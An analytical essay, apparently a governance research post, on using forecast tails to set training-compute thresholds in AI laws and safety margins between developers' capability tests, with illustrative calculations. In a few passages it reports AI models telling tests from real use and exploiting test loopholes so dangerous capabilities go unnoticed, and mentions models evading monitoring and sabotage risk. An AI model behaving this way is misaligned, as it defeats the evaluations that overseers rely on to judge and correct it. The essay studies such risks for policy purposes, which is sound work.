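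AI forecasters aren't independent of human ones. They learn from text that mostly describes slower progress, and when they search the web they read the same benchmark reports and human forecasts as everyone else, so they may start from the same outdated trend. They gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026, as did the top human forecasters, but this agreement adds little because both groups had the same evidence.

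Some experts who spoke to Alexander doubt that AI is an exception, because even good forecasters are sometimes wrong. The systems behind the Automated AI Risk Outlook will face another test in March 2027, for which they forecast an ECI score above Epoch AI's trend line. If the actual score exceeds their forecast, they will have underestimated AI progress even after allowing for some acceleration.

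## How do tail estimates bear on compute thresholds?

The main laws on advanced AI rely on a compute threshold, which triggers legal duties once a developer uses more than a set number of operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) to train a model. Because this number is written into law, legislators can't revise it as quickly as forecasters can revise an estimate that proves too low. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 1,000 of these chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, and 10,000 would perform about 10²⁶.

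A law that applies only above a compute threshold doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute. The relevant tail is therefore the low end of a forecast of how much compute a dangerous capability needs. A capability that needs unusually little compute will tend to arrive early, so this low end is another form of the fast tail.

### How legislators chose the numbers

| Law | Threshold | What happens above it |
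|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The model counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a transparency report for the model, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Duties similar to California's |

In the EU, the provider of such a model has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

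Each number reflects the size of the leading models when legislators chose it. The EU Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as an attempt to cover the frontier as it moves. As of July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model above 10²⁵ operations, though outside estimates also put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which aimed at future models, used 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53 later that year.

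California added its revenue test, then set at $100 million, for a different reason: to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to a mid-2025 California State Assembly analysis. By September, legislators had raised the test to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who the law covers, according to a later Assembly analysis.

New York's legislature also started from a threshold of 10²⁶ in its RAISE Act. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the bill's extra tests based on training costs, of about $100 million for large models and $5 million for some smaller ones. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

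No legislature derived its compute threshold from an elicited tail. California could still do so, because the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires its Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* include whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute as a measure but offer little help in setting the threshold.

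### A threshold from a 5th percentile

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a regulator asks a panel for the smallest amount of compute with which anyone could train a model to carry out a major cyberattack without help. The panel's median is 10²⁷ operations. Its uncertainty about the exponent follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, or one order of magnitude. The low percentiles of the exponent are then

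5th percentile: 27 − 1.64 × 1 ≈ 25.4

1st percentile: 27 − 2.33 × 1 ≈ 24.7

A regulator willing to accept a 5% chance that the capability needs less compute than the threshold would set the threshold at about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or at about 4.7 × 10²⁴ if it accepted only a 1% chance. On the same forecast, that chance is 2% for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 16% for California's 10²⁶. These percentages are upper limits on the chance that the law misses a dangerous model, because someone would also have to train one with that little compute.

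The result depends heavily on the spread, even with the median fixed at 10²⁷.

| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | 5th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.5 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ |

The narrowest panel spread would support a threshold above California's, and the widest would support one well below the EU's. Because experts' ranges are usually too narrow, the regulator has reason to widen them. Widening them by a factor of 1.6, as in the earlier recalibration example, lowers the 5th percentile tenfold. The 1st percentile also depends on the fitted curve. A t curve with five degrees of freedom through the same quartiles would put it about six times lower.

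The form of the question could change the answer just as much. When asked for a 5th percentile, a panellist who on full reflection holds the forecast above might adjust only 60% of the way from the median to that percentile, and so name about 10²⁶ operations. If the regulator instead asked for the chance that 10²⁵ operations would be enough, random misreading of memories could raise the panellist's average answer from 2% to 7%. A regulator with a 5% tolerance would find California's threshold justified by the first answer, but even the EU's too high by the second.

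Defining the capability precisely would remove some of the confusion. The panel would also need to know which training methods to assume and how much compute a user could devote to running the model. Developers could supply seed questions from their own unpublished training runs, such as how much compute a past model needed to reach a certain score.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A fixed threshold covers less over time because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Two years of such progress would divide the compute needed by 36, lowering the 5th percentile in the illustration from 10^25.4 to 10^23.8, or about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. About 64 A100 chips running at full speed could perform that many in a year, so a threshold lowered to match would cover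 many small companies and university laboratories.

If regulators left the existing thresholds alone, the chance that the capability needs less compute than the threshold would rise quickly.

| Threshold | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 2% | 11% | 33% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 16% | 41% | 71% |

A regulator who reviews the threshold once a year should therefore set it at the level needed by the end of the year, which in this example means dividing it by six at the start. Companies face a similar problem when they decide how often to test their models.

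The rate of improvement is itself uncertain. At threefold a year, the 5th percentile after two years would be four times as high as at sixfold, and at twelvefold it would be a quarter as high. Suppose the panel's uncertainty about the yearly rate has a standard deviation of a factor of two, and the rate stays the same in both years. This adds 0.6 orders of magnitude of uncertainty over two years, for a combined standard deviation of

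√(1² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.17

The 5th percentile then falls to about 3.4 × 10²³, roughly half the figure that ignores this uncertainty.

The same rate may not apply to models of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. If this pattern is common, a rate estimated from large models overstates how fast small ones catch up, and the low tail falls more slowly than the illustration implies.

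A sudden advance would have the opposite effect. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken compute thresholds gradually. They also thought improvements after a model's main training were unlikely to let it match models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. A few months later, the first reasoning models caused a jump in capabilities. A panel that extends a smooth yearly rate will leave such jumps out of the tail of its forecast.

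### Powerful models below the threshold

Recent evidence from Anthropic shows that compute and capability can be loosely linked. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's figures on pretraining loss, the training loss before developers refine a model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

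Even with the disclosure, some Claude models may exceed California's threshold. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning. But Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter, points out that the claim covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir_Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for some of the Opus models but now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶. A panel that relied on outside estimates like that earlier guess would have overestimated the compute needed for a given capability.

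SB 53 can miss such models even when it covers their developer. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But the developer only has to publish transparency reports for its frontier models, so a strong model below the threshold doesn't need one.

Reinforcement learning explains part of the gap between compute and capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The tests used different settings, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap equals nearly a year of progress at the recent pace.

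These results weaken one of the arguments for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler reason that more compute lowers a model's loss, and that a lower loss usually brings more capability. They recommend counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually used about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. The EU counts all the compute that developers use to improve a model before release, including compute for generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. This broader count looks better now that developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

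Neither count includes the computation spent when people use the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that letting models work through more intermediate steps had brought especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. A user with a large computing budget may therefore get a dangerous capability from a model that would lack it on an ordinary budget. Researchers eliciting tail estimates could allow for this by specifying the largest computing budget an attacker is likely to have.

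Heim and Koessler suggest a roughly tenfold safety buffer for future improvements made after the main training run, since past ones had matched the effect of up to 5 to 20 times as much training compute. In the illustration, that would lower the threshold from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁴. A regulator who had already allowed for sixfold progress might then count some improvements twice, because an estimate of progress based on finished models' test scores includes gains from training after the main run.

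### A cheap filter

The main argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they are convenient. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can help verify it without learning how the model works. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they come later, cost more and can miss some of a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would go through closer evaluation, and the results would determine which safety measures the developer has to take.

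The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned this approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She doubted that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for. A threshold can flag many harmless models and still be useful, because later tests will clear them. But those tests can't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because it never reaches them.

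Anthropic's figures strengthen Hooker's warning about obsolescence. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 did not cover what the article calls the OpenAI hack, though the reason may be unrelated to compute.

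A threshold based on effective compute would move automatically as algorithms improve. It would be a better guide to capability, but effective compute is much harder to measure than raw compute. Regulators would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and developers usually keep even their raw compute figures secret.

McCandlish says Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. According to Radar Digital, the company also wants limits on the pace of AI development to take into account tests of finished models, the models' ability to evade monitoring, and the share of AI research done by AI. These measures would catch some capable models that use little compute, but the tests would come after much of the training was complete.

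### The cost of a low threshold

Lowering a compute threshold reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model but covers more harmless ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would have passed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). These forecasts depend on estimates of training compute, so they could be too high if other developers have become as efficient as Anthropic. They could also be too low if cheaper hardware lets many more companies train large models.

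David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold could raise costs for smaller developers. He argues that the threshold is about 100 times below the level of leading models and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He has also warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

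Sacks's comparison fits the largest training runs better than most of this year's Claude models, which exceed 10²⁵ operations by less than a factor of ten, if at all. McCandlish argues that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Both men have a stake in the argument, and neither estimates the probability that a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would be dangerous.

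That probability would make it possible to compare the costs. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ brings in 100 more models and that assessing each one costs $5 million, or $500 million in total. In the illustrative forecast, this reduces the chance that the threshold is too high from 16% to 2%. If someone would otherwise train the dangerous model, and assessment would reliably prevent the harm, the change pays for itself when the harm would cost more than

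$500 million / 0.136 ≈ $3.7 billion

With a spread of half an order of magnitude, the break-even figure rises to about $22 billion, because such efficient models are much less likely under that forecast. Lowering the threshold again to 10²⁴ would reduce the chance of a miss by another two percentage points. If that brought in 1,000 more models at the same cost each, the harm would have to exceed about $230 billion to justify the change.

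Regulators can reduce the burden of false alarms by requiring less at the lowest threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. In the illustration, a regulator could require a short notification at the 1st percentile (4.7 × 10²⁴ operations) and a full evaluation at the 5th (2.3 × 10²⁵). California's revenue test also exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, but the exemption would cover a small company that finds an unusually efficient way to train a dangerous model. The case for higher thresholds could strengthen if California makes safety standards mandatory, as *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes, because each false alarm would then impose a heavier burden.

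Another way to limit false alarms is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within one order of magnitude of that run, a manageable number for a regulator. But Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, and the threshold would rise at the same rate. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability sixfold a year, the ratio of the threshold to the 5th-percentile estimate of that compute would grow 24-fold a year.

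## How do tail estimates set safety margins between tests?

A compute threshold determines which models a developer has to test, but not how often. Developers test their most advanced systems at intervals, and capability keeps growing between tests through further training, better tools and new ways of using a model. A sudden jump can take a system past a dangerous level before anyone notices. The usual protection is a safety margin, a gap between measured capability and the level considered dangerous. The right size for that gap depends on the fast tail of the growth forecast, meaning how much capability could grow before the next test in the unlikely case that growth is very fast.

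### From fixed multiples to judgment

The first company rules tied testing to effective compute. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, or every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's early policy called for tests after a fourfold increase or three months, and for a sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level.

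A buffer of this kind gives less time when progress is fast. Suppose a model passes a test with exactly a sixfold buffer in effective compute, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase. Effective compute can then grow only another 1.5-fold before the buffer runs out, and safeguards must be prepared in that time. To illustrate normal progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a threefold yearly increase in computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together give ninefold growth in effective compute. The remaining buffer lasts about ten weeks at that pace and about five at double the pace.

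Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. In a review of its compliance with the earlier rules, posted on the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one subject area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

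Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capability was then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need numerical predictions later. OpenAI had released o1-mini a month before the review, and four months after it, Anthropic's first reasoning model beat the company's previous best model by 7.5 points on the ECI.

Later versions rely more on judgment. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December 2026, sets neither a numerical buffer nor an acceptable probability of crossing a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a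 significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, though no deadline applies to that determination.

Google DeepMind made a similar change in 2025, replacing its compute multiple with an "alert threshold" that signals when a model may reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. A safety margin is meant to give this warning, but "may" could mean a 1% or a 30% chance, and these would require very different thresholds.

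One of Anthropic's current thresholds covers AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company can treat it as met if it observes or expects the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing from November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for a test, but the policy doesn't define how likely the doubling must be. If "expect" means more likely than not, the rule depends only on the median forecast and leaves out the fast tail.

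### Margins and dates in the EU code

Developers can use the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask developers to define levels of risk in advance and to include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, weaknesses in the tests and safeguards that fail. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes this as a duty to quantify the margin, but the code sets no minimum size or required probability.

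The code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with their assumptions. A distribution is much more useful because its 1st percentile can determine the date of the next test. A single expected date doesn't show how early the model could arrive.

### Calculating a margin

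Suppose a developer starts preparing stronger safeguards once a test puts a model within a margin M of the dangerous level. In the worst case, the model scores just outside the margin. It improves until the next test reveals the danger, then keeps improving while the developer prepares. The model's true capability may also have been higher than its score to begin with. To keep the chance of passing the dangerous level without safeguards at 1%, the developer needs

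M = 99th percentile of (growth until the next test + growth during preparation + measurement error)

where measurement error is true capability minus the score.

For an illustration, take growth of 14 ECI points a year, three months between tests and one month to prepare. Expected growth over the four months is about 4.7 points. Suppose that growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, that measurement error has one of 1.5, and that both follow independent bell curves. The combined standard deviation is

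√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5

and the margin is

M = 4.7 + 2.33 × 2.5 ≈ 10.5 points

This margin equals nine months of progress. Since up to three months can pass before a test detects that the model has entered the margin, the developer would start work six to nine months before the trend reaches the dangerous level. The 1% chance of failure applies to a model that scores just below the margin. If the score is equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.5 points below the margin, the average chance of failure is about 0.2%.

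The margin depends on the standard deviation of growth, which someone has to judge. If the true value is 4 points instead of 2, the 10.5-point margin fails about 9% of the time, and a margin that holds 99% of the time would have to be 14.6 points. An error of this size is plausible, since Alpert and Raiffa's students needed ranges more than twice as wide.

Tests may also consistently understate capability. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. If tests understate capability by 2 points on average, the margin has to grow by the full 2 points. Calculating the margin also requires a usable score, and Kinniment and colleagues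 found that such scores are becoming harder to get for the most capable models.

### Why separate percentiles don't add up

A developer might ask different experts for the 99th percentile of each part and add the answers. In the illustration, this gives a margin of about 14.5 points. If growth in separate months is independent, that is 4 points more than the developer needs. The chance of using up the margin is then only about 1 in 24,000, because all three parts would have to go badly at once.

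For rare jumps, adding percentiles can instead make the margin too small. Suppose there is a 0.8% chance of a 10-point jump before the next test, a separate 0.8% chance of one during preparation, and no other growth. The 99th percentile of growth is zero in each period, so a developer who added the two percentiles would leave no margin. But the chance of at least one jump is about 1.6%, so the 99th percentile of total growth is 10 points.

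The parts may also be correlated. If fast growth before the test always continued at the same relative pace during preparation, the 99% margin in the first illustration would rise from 10.5 to 11.9 points. It is therefore better to collect a whole distribution for each part, ask how they are related, and calculate the percentile of the total.

The dangerous level is uncertain too. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has used expert panels to connect benchmark scores with possible harm. In its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, experts estimate how an AI with a given score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation then combines these estimates into an expected harm, which can be used to set the dangerous level. The result still depends on judgments about attacks that may never have happened. If the dangerous level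 in the illustration had a standard deviation of 3 ECI points, the 99% margin would rise to about 13.8.

### Margins during a trend break

The first reasoning models show how a margin based on an established trend can fail. At the start of September 2024, the ECI was rising at about 6 points a year. With the same spreads as in the illustration, a developer would have calculated a margin of 7.8 points. OpenAI's best score then rose by nearly 14 points in a little over three months, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Testing o1-mini would have revealed about half of that rise, which is a good reason to test every major new model in addition to scheduled tests.

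The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models shows a more recent break in trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of these models, with loss measured as log-perplexity on data from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, a safety margin equal to two years of the earlier progress would last less than three and a half months.

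OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that log-perplexity could give developers a shared basis for safety standards. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes that developers agree not to cross a log-perplexity limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity enters a range of about 0.70 to 0.68.

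Suppose developers began preparing at 0.70 and had to be ready by 0.68. They would have about eleven months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one. A fixed limit removes the need to estimate a percentile of growth only if developers stop when they reach it. If they only start preparing then, they still need to know how fast growth could be over the next few months.

Comparing developers by perplexity is difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers perplexity per token and makes Anthropic appear closer to a shared limit. Pretraining loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so a limit based only on pretraining loss could miss another advance like reasoning models.

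### Floods and earthquakes

Other industries also set margins for events too rare to measure. Rongen explains that Dutch flood defences have to handle events with a yearly probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A 1% chance of missing a dangerous AI looks high by comparison, though the figures cover different periods and harms.

Rongen's study of dikes along the Rhine suggests that no single expert should supply the whole margin. The experts who best judged their own uncertainty lacked the technical knowledge to estimate accurately every way a section of dike could fail. Someone with well-calibrated forecasts of ECI scores may similarly know little about how tests understate capability or how long safeguards take to build. A developer could ask forecasters about growth, testers about measurement error and engineers about preparation time.

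Nuclear engineers also check how facilities would perform in earthquakes stronger than the one they design for. The American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for nuclear facilities aims for less than about a 1% chance of unacceptable performance in the design earthquake, and less than about a 10% chance in shaking 50% stronger. The second target offers some protection if experts have underestimated the hazard.

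An AI developer could use a similar check. If capability grew 50% faster than expected, at 21 points a year, the 10.5-point margin would fail about 8% of the time, so it would meet a 10% limit. At double the expected rate, it would fail about 32% of the time. The comparison with earthquakes is imperfect because engineers can study how structures respond to shaking of different strengths, but nobody has a comparable way to test how fast AI might start improving itself.

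### Testing more often

Developers who don't trust a tail estimate can shorten the period it has to cover. The table keeps the one-month preparation time and assumes that growth in separate months is independent.

| Time between tests | 99% margin | Chance of failure if the true growth spread is twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 15.2 points | 10% |
| Three months | 10.5 points | 9% |
| One month | 7.1 points | 7% |

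Monthly tests allow a much smaller margin, but reducing it to 7.1 points gives up most of their safety benefit. A developer who tested monthly and kept the 10.5-point margin would have only about a 0.5% chance of failure with the wider spread. The larger margin also helps with sudden jumps, which are no smaller when tests are more frequent. The ECI jumped by about 4.7 points when reasoning models arrived, and a jump of that size plus two months of ordinary growth would use almost all of a 7.1-point margin.

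More frequent testing takes staff time and may make the tests worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. If monthly tests were cruder and doubled the measurement spread to 3 points, the 99% margin would be about 10 points, hardly less than with careful tests every three months. Quick monthly tests could still warn when a more careful test is needed.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the gap without a full round of tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes requiring them by law, and Anthropic, where he is chief executive, has begun working with some. They might notice a jump during training, but the company would have to give them access to unreleased models.

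A developer can also use the latest score to schedule the next test. With the spreads in the illustration, a model 15 points below the dangerous level needs another test within just under six months. If the growth spread is twice as wide, that limit falls to just over three months. This approach uses expensive tests where they matter most, but it relies on the same uncertain tail and could allow a long gap just before a trend break.

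### Fixed margins and a range of tails

A developer can instead choose a fixed margin without calculating a percentile, such as Anthropic's former sixfold buffer or an amount larger than any jump on record. A fixed margin is easy to check, and a developer can't reduce it by submitting a more optimistic forecast. But it still has some probability of failure, which changes with the pace of progress. The next table compares the calculated margin of 10.5 points with a fixed margin of 15, assuming tests every three months and one month to prepare.

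| Growth over the period | Failure with a 10.5-point margin | Failure with a 15-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 1% | Less than 0.01% |
| Twice the spread | 9% | 0.8% |
| Twice the rate | 32% | 1.2% |
| Twice the rate and twice the spread | 39% | 9% |

With the larger margin, the developer starts preparing about four months earlier. This prevents most of the failures if the trend breaks, but if progress stays on trend, it delays useful products or diverts money from other safety work for very little benefit.

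A developer can also use the table to plan without choosing one tail, by listing several plausible forecasts and requiring the plan to work reasonably well under all of them. Keeping failure to 1% in every row would take a margin of about 19 points, or more than sixteen months of progress at the expected rate. This protects against errors in the weight given to a faster process, which is the hardest number for forecasters to judge. But the most extreme forecast on the list determines the margin, so a developer could shrink it by leaving out an uncomfortable possibility or make it impossibly large by including an absurd one.

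Preparing in advance reduces the dependence on that choice. As Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, it committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that the model did not cross the threshold. This meant doing some of the work the threshold required without waiting for a definite test result. The drawback is that some models may not need that work.

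A developer can also stop increasing capability at the edge of the margin until its safeguards are ready. Suppose the developer in the illustration keeps the 10.5-point margin, tests monthly and stops as soon as a test shows that a model has entered the margin. Even if growth had twice the expected rate and spread, the chance of passing the dangerous level would be only about 0.06%, far below 39%. This result depends on the bell curve being accurate and on the developer stopping when it should.

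Companies have found it hard to promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Under the current policy, whether Anthropic commits to delay depends on its competitors, for example on whether it has a clear lead or they have strong safety measures. The company argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

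Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures catch up. The pause protects the public from misuse of these models, but it doesn't stop capability from growing inside the company.

Other measures slow that internal growth. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At its usual pace, the ECI rises by about half a point in 14 days and by 2.3 to 3.5 points in 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would give testers two or three times the one month allowed for preparation in the illustration, but would delay using each new model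 for research by two or three months.
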